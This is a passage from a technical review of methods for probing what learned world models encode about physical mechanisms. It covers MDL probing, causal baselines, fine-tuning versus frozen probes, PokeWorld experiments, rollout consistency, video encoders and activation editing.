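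For example, suppose half of all tanks have a normal button, which fills the tank when pressed and empties it when released, and the other half have a reversed one. We see one random trial per tank. Let a be +1 for pressed and −1 for released, and let y be +1 for full and −1 for empty. The button is normal exactly when ay = +1, so the pair (a, y) contains the full 1 bit of information about the wiring. But a linear probe on a and y can only guess, so its usable information is 0 bits. If a network has computed ay and stored it in an activation, a linear probe on that activation can recover the full bit. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product itself, so it can recover the full bit from either (a, y) or the activation. Identifying the wiring requires comparing the action with the outcome, and the linear probe tests whether the network has already made that comparison.

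*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the more probability the probe gives the next label, the fewer bits it takes to send. With 1,000 tanks and no probe, sending the wirings takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe has to guess the first 50 labels but then gives every correct answer a probability of 95%. Each later label takes −log₂(0.95), or 0.074 bits, for a total of about 120 bits. If the probe needs 500 labels to reach that point on another representation, the total is about 537 bits. The probe's final accuracy is the same on both representations, but the wiring is much easier to learn from the first.

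### From the questions to the baselines

These measures don't help if the labels are wrong or the test has a shortcut. Most of the following protocol comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

The experimenter should fix the questions and the rules for answering them before training the model, so that neither depends on what the model contains. In a simulated world, the answers come from the equations. Noise can leave a question without a clear answer, so Zhang and colleagues use only questions whose correct answer is more probable than any other by a set margin. If a valve opens after two seconds on 51% of presses and after three seconds on the rest, its delay isn't worth scoring. The experimenter should also choose the layer, probe size and thresholds without using the test data.

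Labels should come from paired interventions, which compare an action with a reference action from the same starting state. Otherwise, a coincidence in the log, such as the operator pressing the button only on dry days, could become a label. Noisy outcomes require repeated trials. Suppose an experimenter tests K candidate effects, with m independent trials of the action and m of the reference for each. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of misclassifying at least one candidate is at most 2Ke^(−mγ²), where γ is the smallest distance between a true effect and the threshold for accepting it. With 100 candidates and γ = 0.2, 208 trials of each kind keep this chance below 5%.

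Without interventions, a probe's label may reflect something other than the property it names. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) examines V-JEPA 2, a JEPA-style model trained on video. Liu converts the model's frozen activations into eight discrete symbols, then compares the symbols for pairs of action categories chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or the timing of the motion. The differences were statistically significant but small, at most 0.117 bits out of a possible 3. Videos of two activities also differ in their backgrounds and objects, so these results don't show that the model represents grasp angle. Liu leaves direct manipulation of the physical variables to later work.

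The mechanism has to vary between environments, because a probe can score perfectly on a constant label without using the representation at all. It should also vary independently of everything visible. If all the pump tanks are steel and all the valve tanks are plastic, a probe that detects only the material will appear to detect the mechanism.

Each environment should then supply either training examples or test examples for the probe, but not both. Otherwise, a few labels from one tank could reveal the answers to all other questions about it. This split also gives a more realistic sample size. Zhang and colleagues' test of the language model Qwen used 360 questions from only six families of environments, so the standard errors treat each family as one unit.

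Renaming the actions and variables in each environment, as Zhang and colleagues did for Qwen, means a probe can't infer the answer from a recurring name. In images, a probe can also infer it from a recurring colour or screen position.

The probe's possible answers should include sensor copies as decoys. Without them, a probe could score well by detecting which variables change after an action, and we would wrongly conclude that it had found the direct target. But a decoy is fair only if the model's input contains an intervention that separates the copy from the original. Zhang and colleagues' Causal Core flags a variable as a possible copy if a simple formula predicts it from the others. In the tank example, it would flag both the level and the gauge, because each predicts the other perfectly. Neither can count as a target until an intervention separates them.

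The final step is to compare the score with baselines. Running the same probe on the raw input shows whether the network has made the answer easier to read. An untrained network of the same architecture is a stricter baseline, because random nonlinear units can make the answer easier to read without any training. In the example with the reversed button, a linear probe on a few dozen random units can almost always recover ay exactly, so beating the raw input by a full bit would not be evidence of learning. Liu's comparison with Gaussian noise doesn't rule out the possibility that random units account for the score.

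A query-only baseline receives the question but no information about the environment. If it beats chance, some of the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions. For Qwen, such a baseline reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions) of 0.736, compared with 0.958 for the linear probe. Guessing would give 0.5, so more than half of the probe's apparent advantage over chance could be obtained from the questions alone. The experiment did not include an untrained network for comparison.

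### Comparing the real rules with altered ones

Some mechanisms can't vary between test examples because the model has trained in only one world. For these mechanisms, Jin and Rinard's latent causal probing compares the world's real rules with invented ones.

The method starts with a causal graph of the training data. In the grid world, a robot starts in state s₀ and follows commands p₁ to pₙ, and each later state depends on the previous state and the latest command. The language model receives the initial grid, the final grid and the program, but not the states in between. For each of these hidden states, the probe has to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces a rock.

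The real rules can affect the probe's accuracy through the language model's training data, the probe's training labels or the probe's test labels. Only the effect through the language model's training data is evidence about the model. Let acc(M, M′) be the accuracy when the language model learned from a world with rules M and the probe's labels follow rules M′. The model's contribution is then

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

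To avoid retraining the language model, Jin and Rinard instead calculate acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′). They call M′ a valid baseline if

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

The right-hand inequality means that their shortcut never exceeds the model's true contribution, so a positive result guarantees a positive contribution. The other inequality gives the same guarantee for a model trained under M′ and probed with M as the baseline.

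The experiment changed the commands' meanings so that "turn right" turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward, and "move" turned it right. These rules should be as easy to learn as the real ones, which is why the inequalities hold. The language model had 350 million parameters and learned from a million programs of 6 to 10 commands. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. For the probing test, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grid in each prompt with the initial grid, so the probe couldn't benefit from a visible answer. They also used programs of 1 to 15 commands, whereas the training data had included final grids only for programs of 6 to 10.

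| States | Hidden layers in the probe | Accuracy under the real rules | Advantage over the altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 commands | 1 | about 48% | about 12 points |
| After 6 to 10 commands | 2 | about 51% | about 15 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | 1 | about 52% | about 4 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | 2 | about 58% | about 7 points |

Raw accuracy was higher for states that never appeared in training, but the advantage over the altered-rules baseline was much smaller. This may be because a probe can easily work out the robot's position after one or two commands, whichever rules apply. Linear probes also showed an advantage, though a smaller one than the larger probes. Subtracting the baseline therefore lets researchers use larger probes without crediting the language model for what the probe computes.

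The result depends heavily on how the rules are altered. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the advantage fell to about zero, because the robot's path was usually a mirror image of the original and the labels hardly changed. They argue that a zero result under one valid baseline isn't evidence against the model, and that a single positive result is enough to accept the hypothesis. Experimenters may then be tempted to try baselines until one gives a positive result, so they should choose the baselines in advance as well.

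The method also requires knowing how the data would look under different rules. That is easy for an invented programming language, but Jin and Rinard point out that nobody knows what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Because the probe reads states, a positive result shows only that the activations fit the real rules better than the altered ones, not that a probe could read the rules themselves.

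### Should the test change the model?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, object to testing only frozen activations. Several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a standard probe can't determine which one the model uses. They therefore test how the model learns, by fine-tuning copies of it on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state. If the model generalises according to that state, each copy should make the same prediction for any two inputs that share a state, and often different predictions for inputs that don't.

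In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planetary positions, using 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with labels that were linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

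The transformer also did badly when fine-tuned to predict gravitational force. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas for the transformer's predictions, including one with the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The same search found Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple nearest-neighbour model with access to the true state.

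All five formulas come from the same fine-tuned transformer, evaluated on different random points. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, poor predictions could make the search for a formula unstable even if the transformer had only one bad rule.

Their results for the board game Othello also show that pretraining can help with a new task even when the model scores low on this test. A transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for distinguishing different ones, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer did as well or better, with 0.708 and 0.843. Yet pretraining raised accuracy from 75% to 96% on another fine-tuning task, predicting which player had more pieces on the board. The pretrained model also tended to treat different boards as the same if they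 had the same legal moves, and it doesn't need to tell such boards apart to predict a legal next move.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a method they call PhyIP, which freezes the transformer and trains one linear probe, with the same weights at every time step, to predict the force. They compared it with other methods on 50 test sets outside the training distribution:

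| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen activations | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The nonlinear probe did about as well as the linear one, so the results depended on whether the network stayed frozen. Full fine-tuning greatly changed the activations in the deeper layers. Speed and distance from the star became harder to read, while mass did not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the pretraining data covered a wide range of masses.

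This explanation fits only some of Vafa and colleagues' results. The five strange formulas came from a network fine-tuned on about 9,000 systems with varied star masses, so narrow data can't be the only reason it failed. The team also tested three large language models from 2025 without changing any weights. They put ten of a system's 450 force values in the prompt and asked for the rest, and most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models now exist.

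Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predict simulated fluids, including a supernova that all of them predicted badly. A linear probe on the frozen activations estimated the supernova's internal energy with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, probably because the network learned about energy from the new labels.

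The evidence from the frozen probes has gaps too. Internò and colleagues chose which layer of the orbit transformer to probe by comparing scores on the same 50 test sets, which can inflate the reported correlation. They also didn't include an untrained transformer in their comparison. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave a formula with a 1/r² term, but the formula also has a leftover term and lacks the product of the two masses.

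One of their fluid experiments shows why the baseline needs the same kind of probe. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the internal energy was 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the whole domain, and pressure was one of the network's inputs. The probe on the activations applied the same weights at every location, summed the results, and reached a correlation of 0.83. The raw-input baseline fitted a separate weight for each input value and reached only 0.32. If it had also shared weights across locations, it could have learned to multiply the pressure by 1.5 and sum the results. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the network learned any physics.

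The two groups' orbit results are compatible because a frozen probe tests whether a certain kind of probe can read a quantity, while fine-tuning tests what the model generalises from a few new examples. The force could be easy to read from one layer even if further training finds a solution that ignores it. Internò and colleagues' result therefore undermines the inference that bad generalisation means missing information, but not the finding that the model generalised badly. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to give the frozen probe and the fine-tuned network the same labels.

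Neither experiment tests knowledge of gravity as a mechanism, as the protocol above defines it. The force is a function of the current masses and distance, and it follows an inverse-square law in every simulated world. A probe for the law would need some worlds where gravity falls off differently with distance, and would have to identify which kind of world an orbit came from.

### Fixed random projections

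In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) draw 256 random directions in activation space and keep them fixed while the model trains. At several points in training, they measure how closely the activations along each direction track some property of the inputs. This requires neither fine-tuning the model nor fitting a probe's direction to the labels. Because the directions never change, any increase in tracking has to come from the representation. In a stricter version, they remove the part of each direction that the model's output layer reads, so what remains has no direct effect on the training loss.

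The probed property was difficulty, meaning the size of the fully trained model's error on each example. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the average R² for a single random direction rose from 0.028 to 0.064 during training, and a trained linear probe's R² rose from 0.097 to 0.190. In an image classifier, the trained probe's R² rose from 0.005 to 0.189, while the R² for random directions stayed close to zero.

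A mechanism is different from difficulty, and random directions could easily miss one. The classifier's representation had 192 dimensions. Suppose a representation of that size had equal variance in every direction and encoded a tank's wiring along exactly one of them. A trained linear probe could read the wiring perfectly, but the average squared correlation between the wiring and a random direction would be only 1/192, or about 0.005.

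## Which mechanisms can be read from trained world models?

Experimenters can follow this protocol most closely in a simulator. Tan and colleagues did so with PokeWorld, in which a robot finger pushes objects that look alike but differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness.

### Hidden physics in PokeWorld

In PokeWorld's two-dimensional arena, the velocity v of the pushed object follows

m dv/dt = f_c − γmv + f_w,

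where m is the object's mass, γ is its drag, f_c is the contact force from the finger and f_w is the force from a wall. The contact force has size kd^(3/2), where k is the stiffness and d is how far the finger and the object overlap.

Each parameter affects a different part of the episode. When nothing touches the object, mass cancels out of the equation, so a free glide reveals drag but not mass. A push reveals mass, because the same push changes a light object's velocity more than a heavy one's. Stiff and soft objects move almost the same way after contact, so stiffness appears mainly in the touch readings, where a stiff object produces a short, high peak in force and a soft one produces a long, low peak.

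The world models are JEPA-style networks with about five million weights. All receive images and actions, and predict their own embeddings (the encoder's outputs) 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some also receive two other streams, touch readings and the finger's position and velocity, and some are trained to predict one or both of these streams. After training, a linear probe estimates each parameter from the frozen network's summary of the last 16 steps.

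A low probe score could simply mean that the observations never revealed the parameter. To check this, Tan and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, called a GRU, to predict each parameter directly from the raw observations and actions. They call its score a recovery reference. These are the R² scores on episodes that neither the probe nor the GRU trained on, for stretches in which the finger touches the object (the probes and the GRU predict the logarithms of mass and stiffness):

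| Extra inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Touch and finger | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| None | Finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| None | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| None | Touch and finger | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Touch and finger | Touch and finger | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Touch and finger | GRU trained on the parameters | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

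Stiffness can be read from every model trained to predict touch, including those that never receive touch readings, but not from models that use touch only as an input. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of contact frames in the touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness score of the model with all inputs and targets fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

The likely explanation is that a network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average future, given what it has observed. Storing a parameter lowers the loss only if the parameter changes that average. Stiffness hardly affects where the object goes, so it barely helps predict later images. A model that receives touch readings without having to predict them can leave them out of its embeddings, and then it doesn't need stiffness. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to reconstruct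 pixels instead of predicting embeddings. The stiffness score was 0.57 with touch as a target and −0.01 without it, though they ran this comparison only once.

### What the recovery reference measures

Some of the world models exceed the recovery reference, which is not an upper bound because it is the score of one particular network trained on limited data. A GRU that received only the actions and the object's trajectory, extracted from the images, scored −0.03 on stiffness, while two world models that received only actions and images scored 0.43 and 0.47. One possible reason is that the images also show the finger, whose overlap with the object depends on stiffness. When Tan and colleagues trained a world model on the parameters directly, its probe scores exceeded the reference for all three parameters, with 0.92 against 0.78 for stiffness.

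The reference therefore shows that the observations contain at least that much information. A probe score far below the reference means the information is either missing from the representation or hard for the probe to read.

The gap could also be partly because the GRU is nonlinear and the probe is linear. A linear probe on the raw inputs scored 0.20 for stiffness. Training with touch as a target raised the score above that baseline, and training with touch only as an input lowered it. Tan and colleagues also tried probes with hidden layers, which gave the same pattern for stiffness but scored lower than the linear probes on mass and drag in every model. A larger probe should do at least as well as a linear one, so these probably fitted their training data badly, and their results can't show that the information is gone.

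### How far ahead the model predicts

Predicting further ahead made motion easier to read. In models with only images and actions, when the model predicted only the next step, a probe recovered the object's position and velocity with R² scores of 0.85 and 0.30. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these scores to 0.99 and 0.64. Three separate predictions of the next step, with the same total weight in the loss, gave only 0.39 for velocity, so the improvement came mostly from the longer horizon.

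The equation of motion suggests why. Suppose an object starts gliding at 0.4 units per second, and each step takes 0.05 seconds. In one step it moves 0.0195 units if its drag is 1 and 0.0186 units if its drag is 3. After 16 steps it has moved about 0.22 or 0.12 units. The gap between the two predictions has grown about a hundredfold, so ignoring drag causes a much larger error over 16 steps than over one.

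Even so, drag remained hard to read in models that predicted 16 steps ahead. During contact, the finger's pushes affect the object's future much more than drag does. On free glides, the GRU recovered drag almost perfectly from images alone, with a score of 0.99. The probe on the model with all inputs and targets also did much better on these glides than during contact, but fell well short of the GRU. The probe's score was only 0.13 on another set of glides from the same study, so the result depends heavily on which stretches the experimenter selects.

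### When forecasts and probes disagree

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the models' forecasts depend on each parameter. They estimated how much a predicted outcome changes with the parameter, and divided this by how much the real outcome changes. They call the result the slope ratio. If an extra unit of drag shortens real glides by 3 centimetres and predicted glides by 1.5, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 0 means the forecast doesn't change with the parameter.

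On free glides, the model with all inputs and targets made forecasts that were too short overall, but they shortened with drag at about the right rate (a slope ratio of 1.04). This was true even though a linear probe could read drag only partially.

Conversely, a probe can read a parameter accurately from a model that forecasts its effect wrongly. Another model was trained with extra targets in which each parameter appears linearly. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of speed over four steps, which is −0.2γ. A probe then read drag from free glides almost perfectly, but in the model's forecasts, objects with more drag glided further than objects with less, which is the opposite of drag's real effect.

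They then compared this model with a baseline and with a model that received the true parameters as inputs. All three also received the object's position and velocity. The mass test compared the displacement after 16 steps of pushing with the displacement from the same starting state if the finger applied no force. The stiffness test compared a push with a retreat, and the drag test began when the finger let go of a moving object.

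| Parameter | Measurement | Baseline | Extra targets | Given the true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Probe score | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass | Slope ratio | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | Probe score | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness | Slope ratio | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag | Probe score | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag | Slope ratio | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read, but the forecasts still depended far too little on either property. The results were better for stiffness, probably because all these models had to predict peak force directly.

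The predicted effects of pushes were also inaccurate. Tan and colleagues measured the squared error relative to the size of the true effects, so predicting no effect gives an error of 1. The three models had errors of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.65. Always predicting the average effect of a push gives 0.51 on the same test, so all three models did worse than that, even the one that received the true mass.

The architecture of the earlier models prevents them from giving the right answer. To forecast more than one step ahead, they add a term computed from the history to a term computed from the planned actions. When we compare two plans from the same state, the history term cancels out, so the predicted difference between the plans is the same for a light object and a heavy one, however well a probe can read mass. For the three models in the table, the researchers replaced this sum with a network that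 combines history and actions.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the forecasting error came from the representation or from how the forecast was trained. They froze the model with extra targets and trained new forecasting heads (small output networks) on simulated pushes. A head trained to predict future embeddings had an error of 0.34, while one trained to predict the difference the push makes had an error of 0.19. Adding the true parameters barely reduced the first head's error, to 0.33, but reduced the second's to 0.15. They conclude that the head's objective limits accuracy more than the representation's content does.

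Their appendix complicates this conclusion. A head trained on the difference also reached an error of 0.19 on the frozen baseline, where a linear estimate of mass scored only 0.12. But its slope ratio for mass was 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the corresponding head on the other model, so most of the drop in error didn't require information about mass. The new objective improved the average forecast in both models, but the forecast depended on mass only in the model whose representation made mass available.

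### Force readings from real robots

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a collection of recordings from real robots. It has no labels for mass or stiffness, so they probed for the force at the robot's wrist. The scores below are for a Flexiv robot on tasks that the models had not trained on:

| Model | Current force | Force 0.4 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
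| Receives force but doesn't predict it | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Receives and predicts force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Predicts force but doesn't receive it | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Same inputs, untrained | 0.91 | 0.38 |

An untrained network passes the force reading through to its embedding, where a probe can recover it. After training without force as a target, the probe can no longer recover the reading. Training with force as a target keeps it recoverable and improves the probe's prediction of future force, which is then about as good as that of a GRU given the raw sensor history (0.46).

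Predicting force without receiving it didn't help here, unlike in PokeWorld, possibly because the camera images contain too little information about the force. On a second robot, a KUKA arm, a probe could read force only from the model that both received and predicted it. But the researchers report no KUKA model that received force without predicting it, so the most important comparison is missing. The recordings support the finding that prediction targets affect what a network keeps, but they don't test whether it keeps a mechanism, because force is part of the state.

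### Accurate states, inaccurate dynamics

An experimenter can't use a probe to test a mechanism that never varies, but can still test the network's own predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) do this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* for three simulated tasks with fixed, deterministic physics. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright, and in CartPole, it swings up a pole by moving the cart underneath. Reacher is the two-jointed arm from earlier sections.

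Let f be the true rule for the next state and r(s) the model's representation of state s. The model predicts the next representation with a learned function f̂. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the model faithful if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a, and if different states always have different representations. The equation means that predicting from today's representation gives the same result as waiting for the next state and encoding that.

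Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures the first condition. The model encodes the start of an episode, then predicts H steps ahead using the recorded actions and its own earlier predictions. LRC is the R² between the predicted representation and the one the model computes from the actual observations at step H. A perfect score is 100%, and always predicting the average representation gives 0%.

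A high LRC isn't enough on its own. If a model represented only the colour of a water tank, its LRC would be 100%, because the colour never changes. The second condition excludes this model, which gives a full tank and an empty one the same representation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train nonlinear probes to recover the state.

The first demonstration of the difference between states and dynamics used no learned model. A planner controlled CartPole using the real simulator to predict the results of its actions, with increasing amounts of noise added to those predictions. The representation was the true state, so a state probe scored perfectly by construction at every noise level, but LRC and reward both fell as the noise increased.

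In another version, they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed, but reward could remain high because the planner kept receiving new observations. LRC therefore does not directly measure how well a model can control something either.

They then tested three world models. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations and predicting rewards, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstruction, and LeWorldModel uses neither rewards nor reconstruction. The table shows results for CartPole, with LRC after 10 steps (0.2 seconds). The pixel rewards for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 come from *world2vec*, a companion paper from the same laboratory (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026). The maximum reward is 1,000.

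| Model | LRC from true states | LRC from pixels | Reward from true states | Reward from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 871 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 878 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 757 | 151 |

TD-MPC2 earns as much reward from pixels as from true states, though its predictions from pixels are poor after only ten steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its training permits shortcuts that work for one task, or that its policy and value networks contain the missing predictive information. The second explanation would fit Letcher and colleagues' finding that Q-values can encode an environment's dynamics.

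The paper's abstract states that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This claim is too strong for LeWorldModel with true states, which had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and a reward of 757. It fits the pixel results better.

LeWorldModel's low reward from pixels is also hard to interpret because the model has no policy, so a separate planner has to search for actions that bring the system close to a goal. Swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps, so accurate predictions over ten steps may not be enough. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, show that the way a planner scores predictions can make this type of model look worse than it is. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tried several planners and two scoring methods and reported the best results, but a better planner could still exist.

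### Velocity and nonlinear observations

Part of the difference between pixels and true states comes from velocity, which a single image doesn't show. Across the three tasks, probes recovered positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions, and velocities with errors of 3–22%. An error of 100% is that of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the pixel models the true velocities in CartPole. LRC after ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8% for TD-MPC2 and from 96.7% to 99.6% for LeWorldModel, but fell from 63.8% to 37.9% for DreamerV3. Accurate velocity wasn't enough for longer predictions. A version of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the true velocities had a velocity error of only 1.8% and a reward of 865, but its LRC dropped from 79.5% after ten steps to 5.0% after thirty.

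Another experiment replaced the images with the true state, scrambled by an invertible nonlinear function that preserved all the information. LeWorldModel solved CartPole when the function had one layer, but failed when it had two layers or when the input was images. The probe's position error was about 0.5% with one layer, just over 1.5% with two, and slightly above 1% with images. All three would normally count as excellent probe scores.

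The researchers present their results from these small, deterministic systems as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model. The results don't show how common the problem is in larger models.

### Training on longer predictions

Schmidt and colleagues show that models can learn accurate dynamics from pixels. Their world2vec models learn how fast the representation changes, and train on up to 40 steps of their own predictions. As in PokeWorld, predicting further ahead helped. Averaged over the three tasks, LRC after one second was 96–98%, compared with 37–51% in similar models trained on single steps. The better of the two world2vec versions scored 826 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher.

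CartPole from pixels remained unsolved, with rewards of 221 and 232. In one set of CartPole runs, the model predicted its own representation well, with an LRC of 88.9% after one second. But that representation was missing much of the state, which a nonlinear probe recovered with an R² of only 0.39.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *JEPA-x* that making the state easier to read doesn't necessarily improve predictions. They started from LeWorldModel and trained it on simulated robot tasks, such as stacking blocks and inserting pegs. One variant also had to output the objects' physical state. JEPA-x instead adds a second encoder for the physical state during training. Predictions from either the images or the physical state must match the future representations of both.

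To test the representation separately from its original predictor, they froze each image encoder and trained a new predictor on it. Drift is the new predictor's error relative to the error from assuming that nothing changes:

| Model | R² for object position | Drift | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| Also outputs the state | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |

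JEPA-x had the same probe score as the original model but made much more accurate predictions. The benefit for control depended on the task. In separate tests on Reacher and on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, JEPA-x also reduced drift, but its success rate was within one percentage point of the original model's.

### Mass and friction in pretrained video encoders

PokeWorld's models are much smaller than the video encoders that many robotics researchers use. *CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tested several of these encoders on simulated boxes with different masses and friction. A puck strikes each box twice at known speeds, and the encoder receives video of both slides. A third video stops at the moment of impact, and a linear readout on the frozen features has to predict how far the box will slide.

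Videos of the box's two earlier slides raised R² by about 0.5 in a scene with a fixed camera and an otherwise empty table. Replacing them with videos of a different box removed the whole improvement, so the readout was using the history of this particular box. But an untrained vision transformer (ViT) scored almost as well as the best encoder. With a fixed camera, the distance a box slides corresponds directly to a change in pixel positions, which a linear readout can recover from almost any features.

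Mehta and Baviskar then changed the camera position, lighting, floor colour and background objects for every video. They also had the readout choose a push speed to slide the box to a target distance, and measured the median miss:

| Features | R², fixed scene | R², varied scene | Miss, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 mm |
| Differences between frames | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 mm |
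| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 mm |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 mm |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 mm |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 12.7 mm |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 mm |
| Untrained ViT | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 mm |

A readout given only the puck's speed had an R² of 0.514 and an error of 19.0 mm in the varied scene. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, which were trained to predict parts of videos, did better than the three pretrained encoders that process each frame separately (VC-1, R3M and DINOv2). Simple differences between frames did better than VideoMAE, so a high score doesn't require a sophisticated representation of physics.

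Predicting the third slide doesn't require separate knowledge of mass and friction either. In an idealised collision, a box's sliding distance is proportional to the square of the puck's speed, and the box's mass and friction together determine the constant. If a box slides 60 mm when the puck moves at 0.45 metres per second, it will slide about 107 mm at 0.6. The readout can therefore predict the third slide from an earlier distance and the two speeds. These values contain information about how the box responds to a push, but they wouldn't be enough to predict the distance on a different floor.

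Direct probes for mass and friction were less reliable. Joining the features of successive frames instead of averaging them raised the untrained network's friction score from 0.361 to 0.672, but didn't change its prediction of the sliding distance. When Mehta and Baviskar removed the linearly readable information about mass from the raw-pixel features, R² fell by 0.001 in the fixed scene and 0.350 in the varied one. They suggest that in the fixed scene the readout could still get the sliding distance from the object's position in many frames.

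A readout trained on simulated video can also fail on real video. In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a nonlinear readout on frozen V-JEPA 2 features to estimate friction from 10,000 simulated videos of sliding objects. Its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.87 on similar videos, 0.56 when the viewpoint and lighting changed, and 0.21 on 100 real videos. A method that tracks the object and calculates its deceleration reached 0.83 on the real videos, so they contain enough information to estimate friction.

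When Zhan and colleagues trained the readout further on real videos whose objects and surfaces differed from those in the test, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.73. V-JEPA 2 stayed frozen throughout, so its features must already have contained much of the information about friction that the readout trained in simulation had failed to recover.

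## Does the model use the mechanism that a probe can read?

A probe may read a mechanism perfectly even if the network doesn't use that information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers edit the activations partway through a run and check whether the output changes.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Shifting adds a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation vector, v is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the size of the shift. Swapping, also called activation patching, replaces some activations with those the network computed from a different input. Erasing removes the part of the activations along one or more directions, ideally until no linear probe can recover the feature.

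Suppose a network forecasts whether a water tank will be full, and its state has only two numbers. The first, z₁, is +1 for the valve wiring and −1 for the pump wiring. The second, z₂, is +1 if the operator pressed the button and −1 otherwise. Pressing the button fills the tank under either wiring, so the network forecasts "full" whenever z₂ is positive, regardless of z₁. A probe on z₁ identifies the wiring every time. But the network doesn't use the wiring, so its forecast stays the same if we shift z₁ from +1 to −1 or erase it by setting it to 0.

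An edit that also changes z₂ can wrongly suggest that the network uses the wiring. Suppose we replace the whole state of a valve tank whose button is pressed, (1, 1), with that of a pump tank whose button is not, (−1, −1). The forecast changes from full to empty, but only because the swap also changed z₂. Shifting the state along a probe's direction can cause the same error. If operators mostly pressed the buttons of valve tanks, the wiring and the press are correlated, and a probe for the wiring may put weight on both numbers. If its direction is (0.8, 0.6), subtracting twice this direction moves (1, 1) to (−0.6, −0.2), and the forecast changes to empty although the network ignores the wiring.

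### What a causal world model adds

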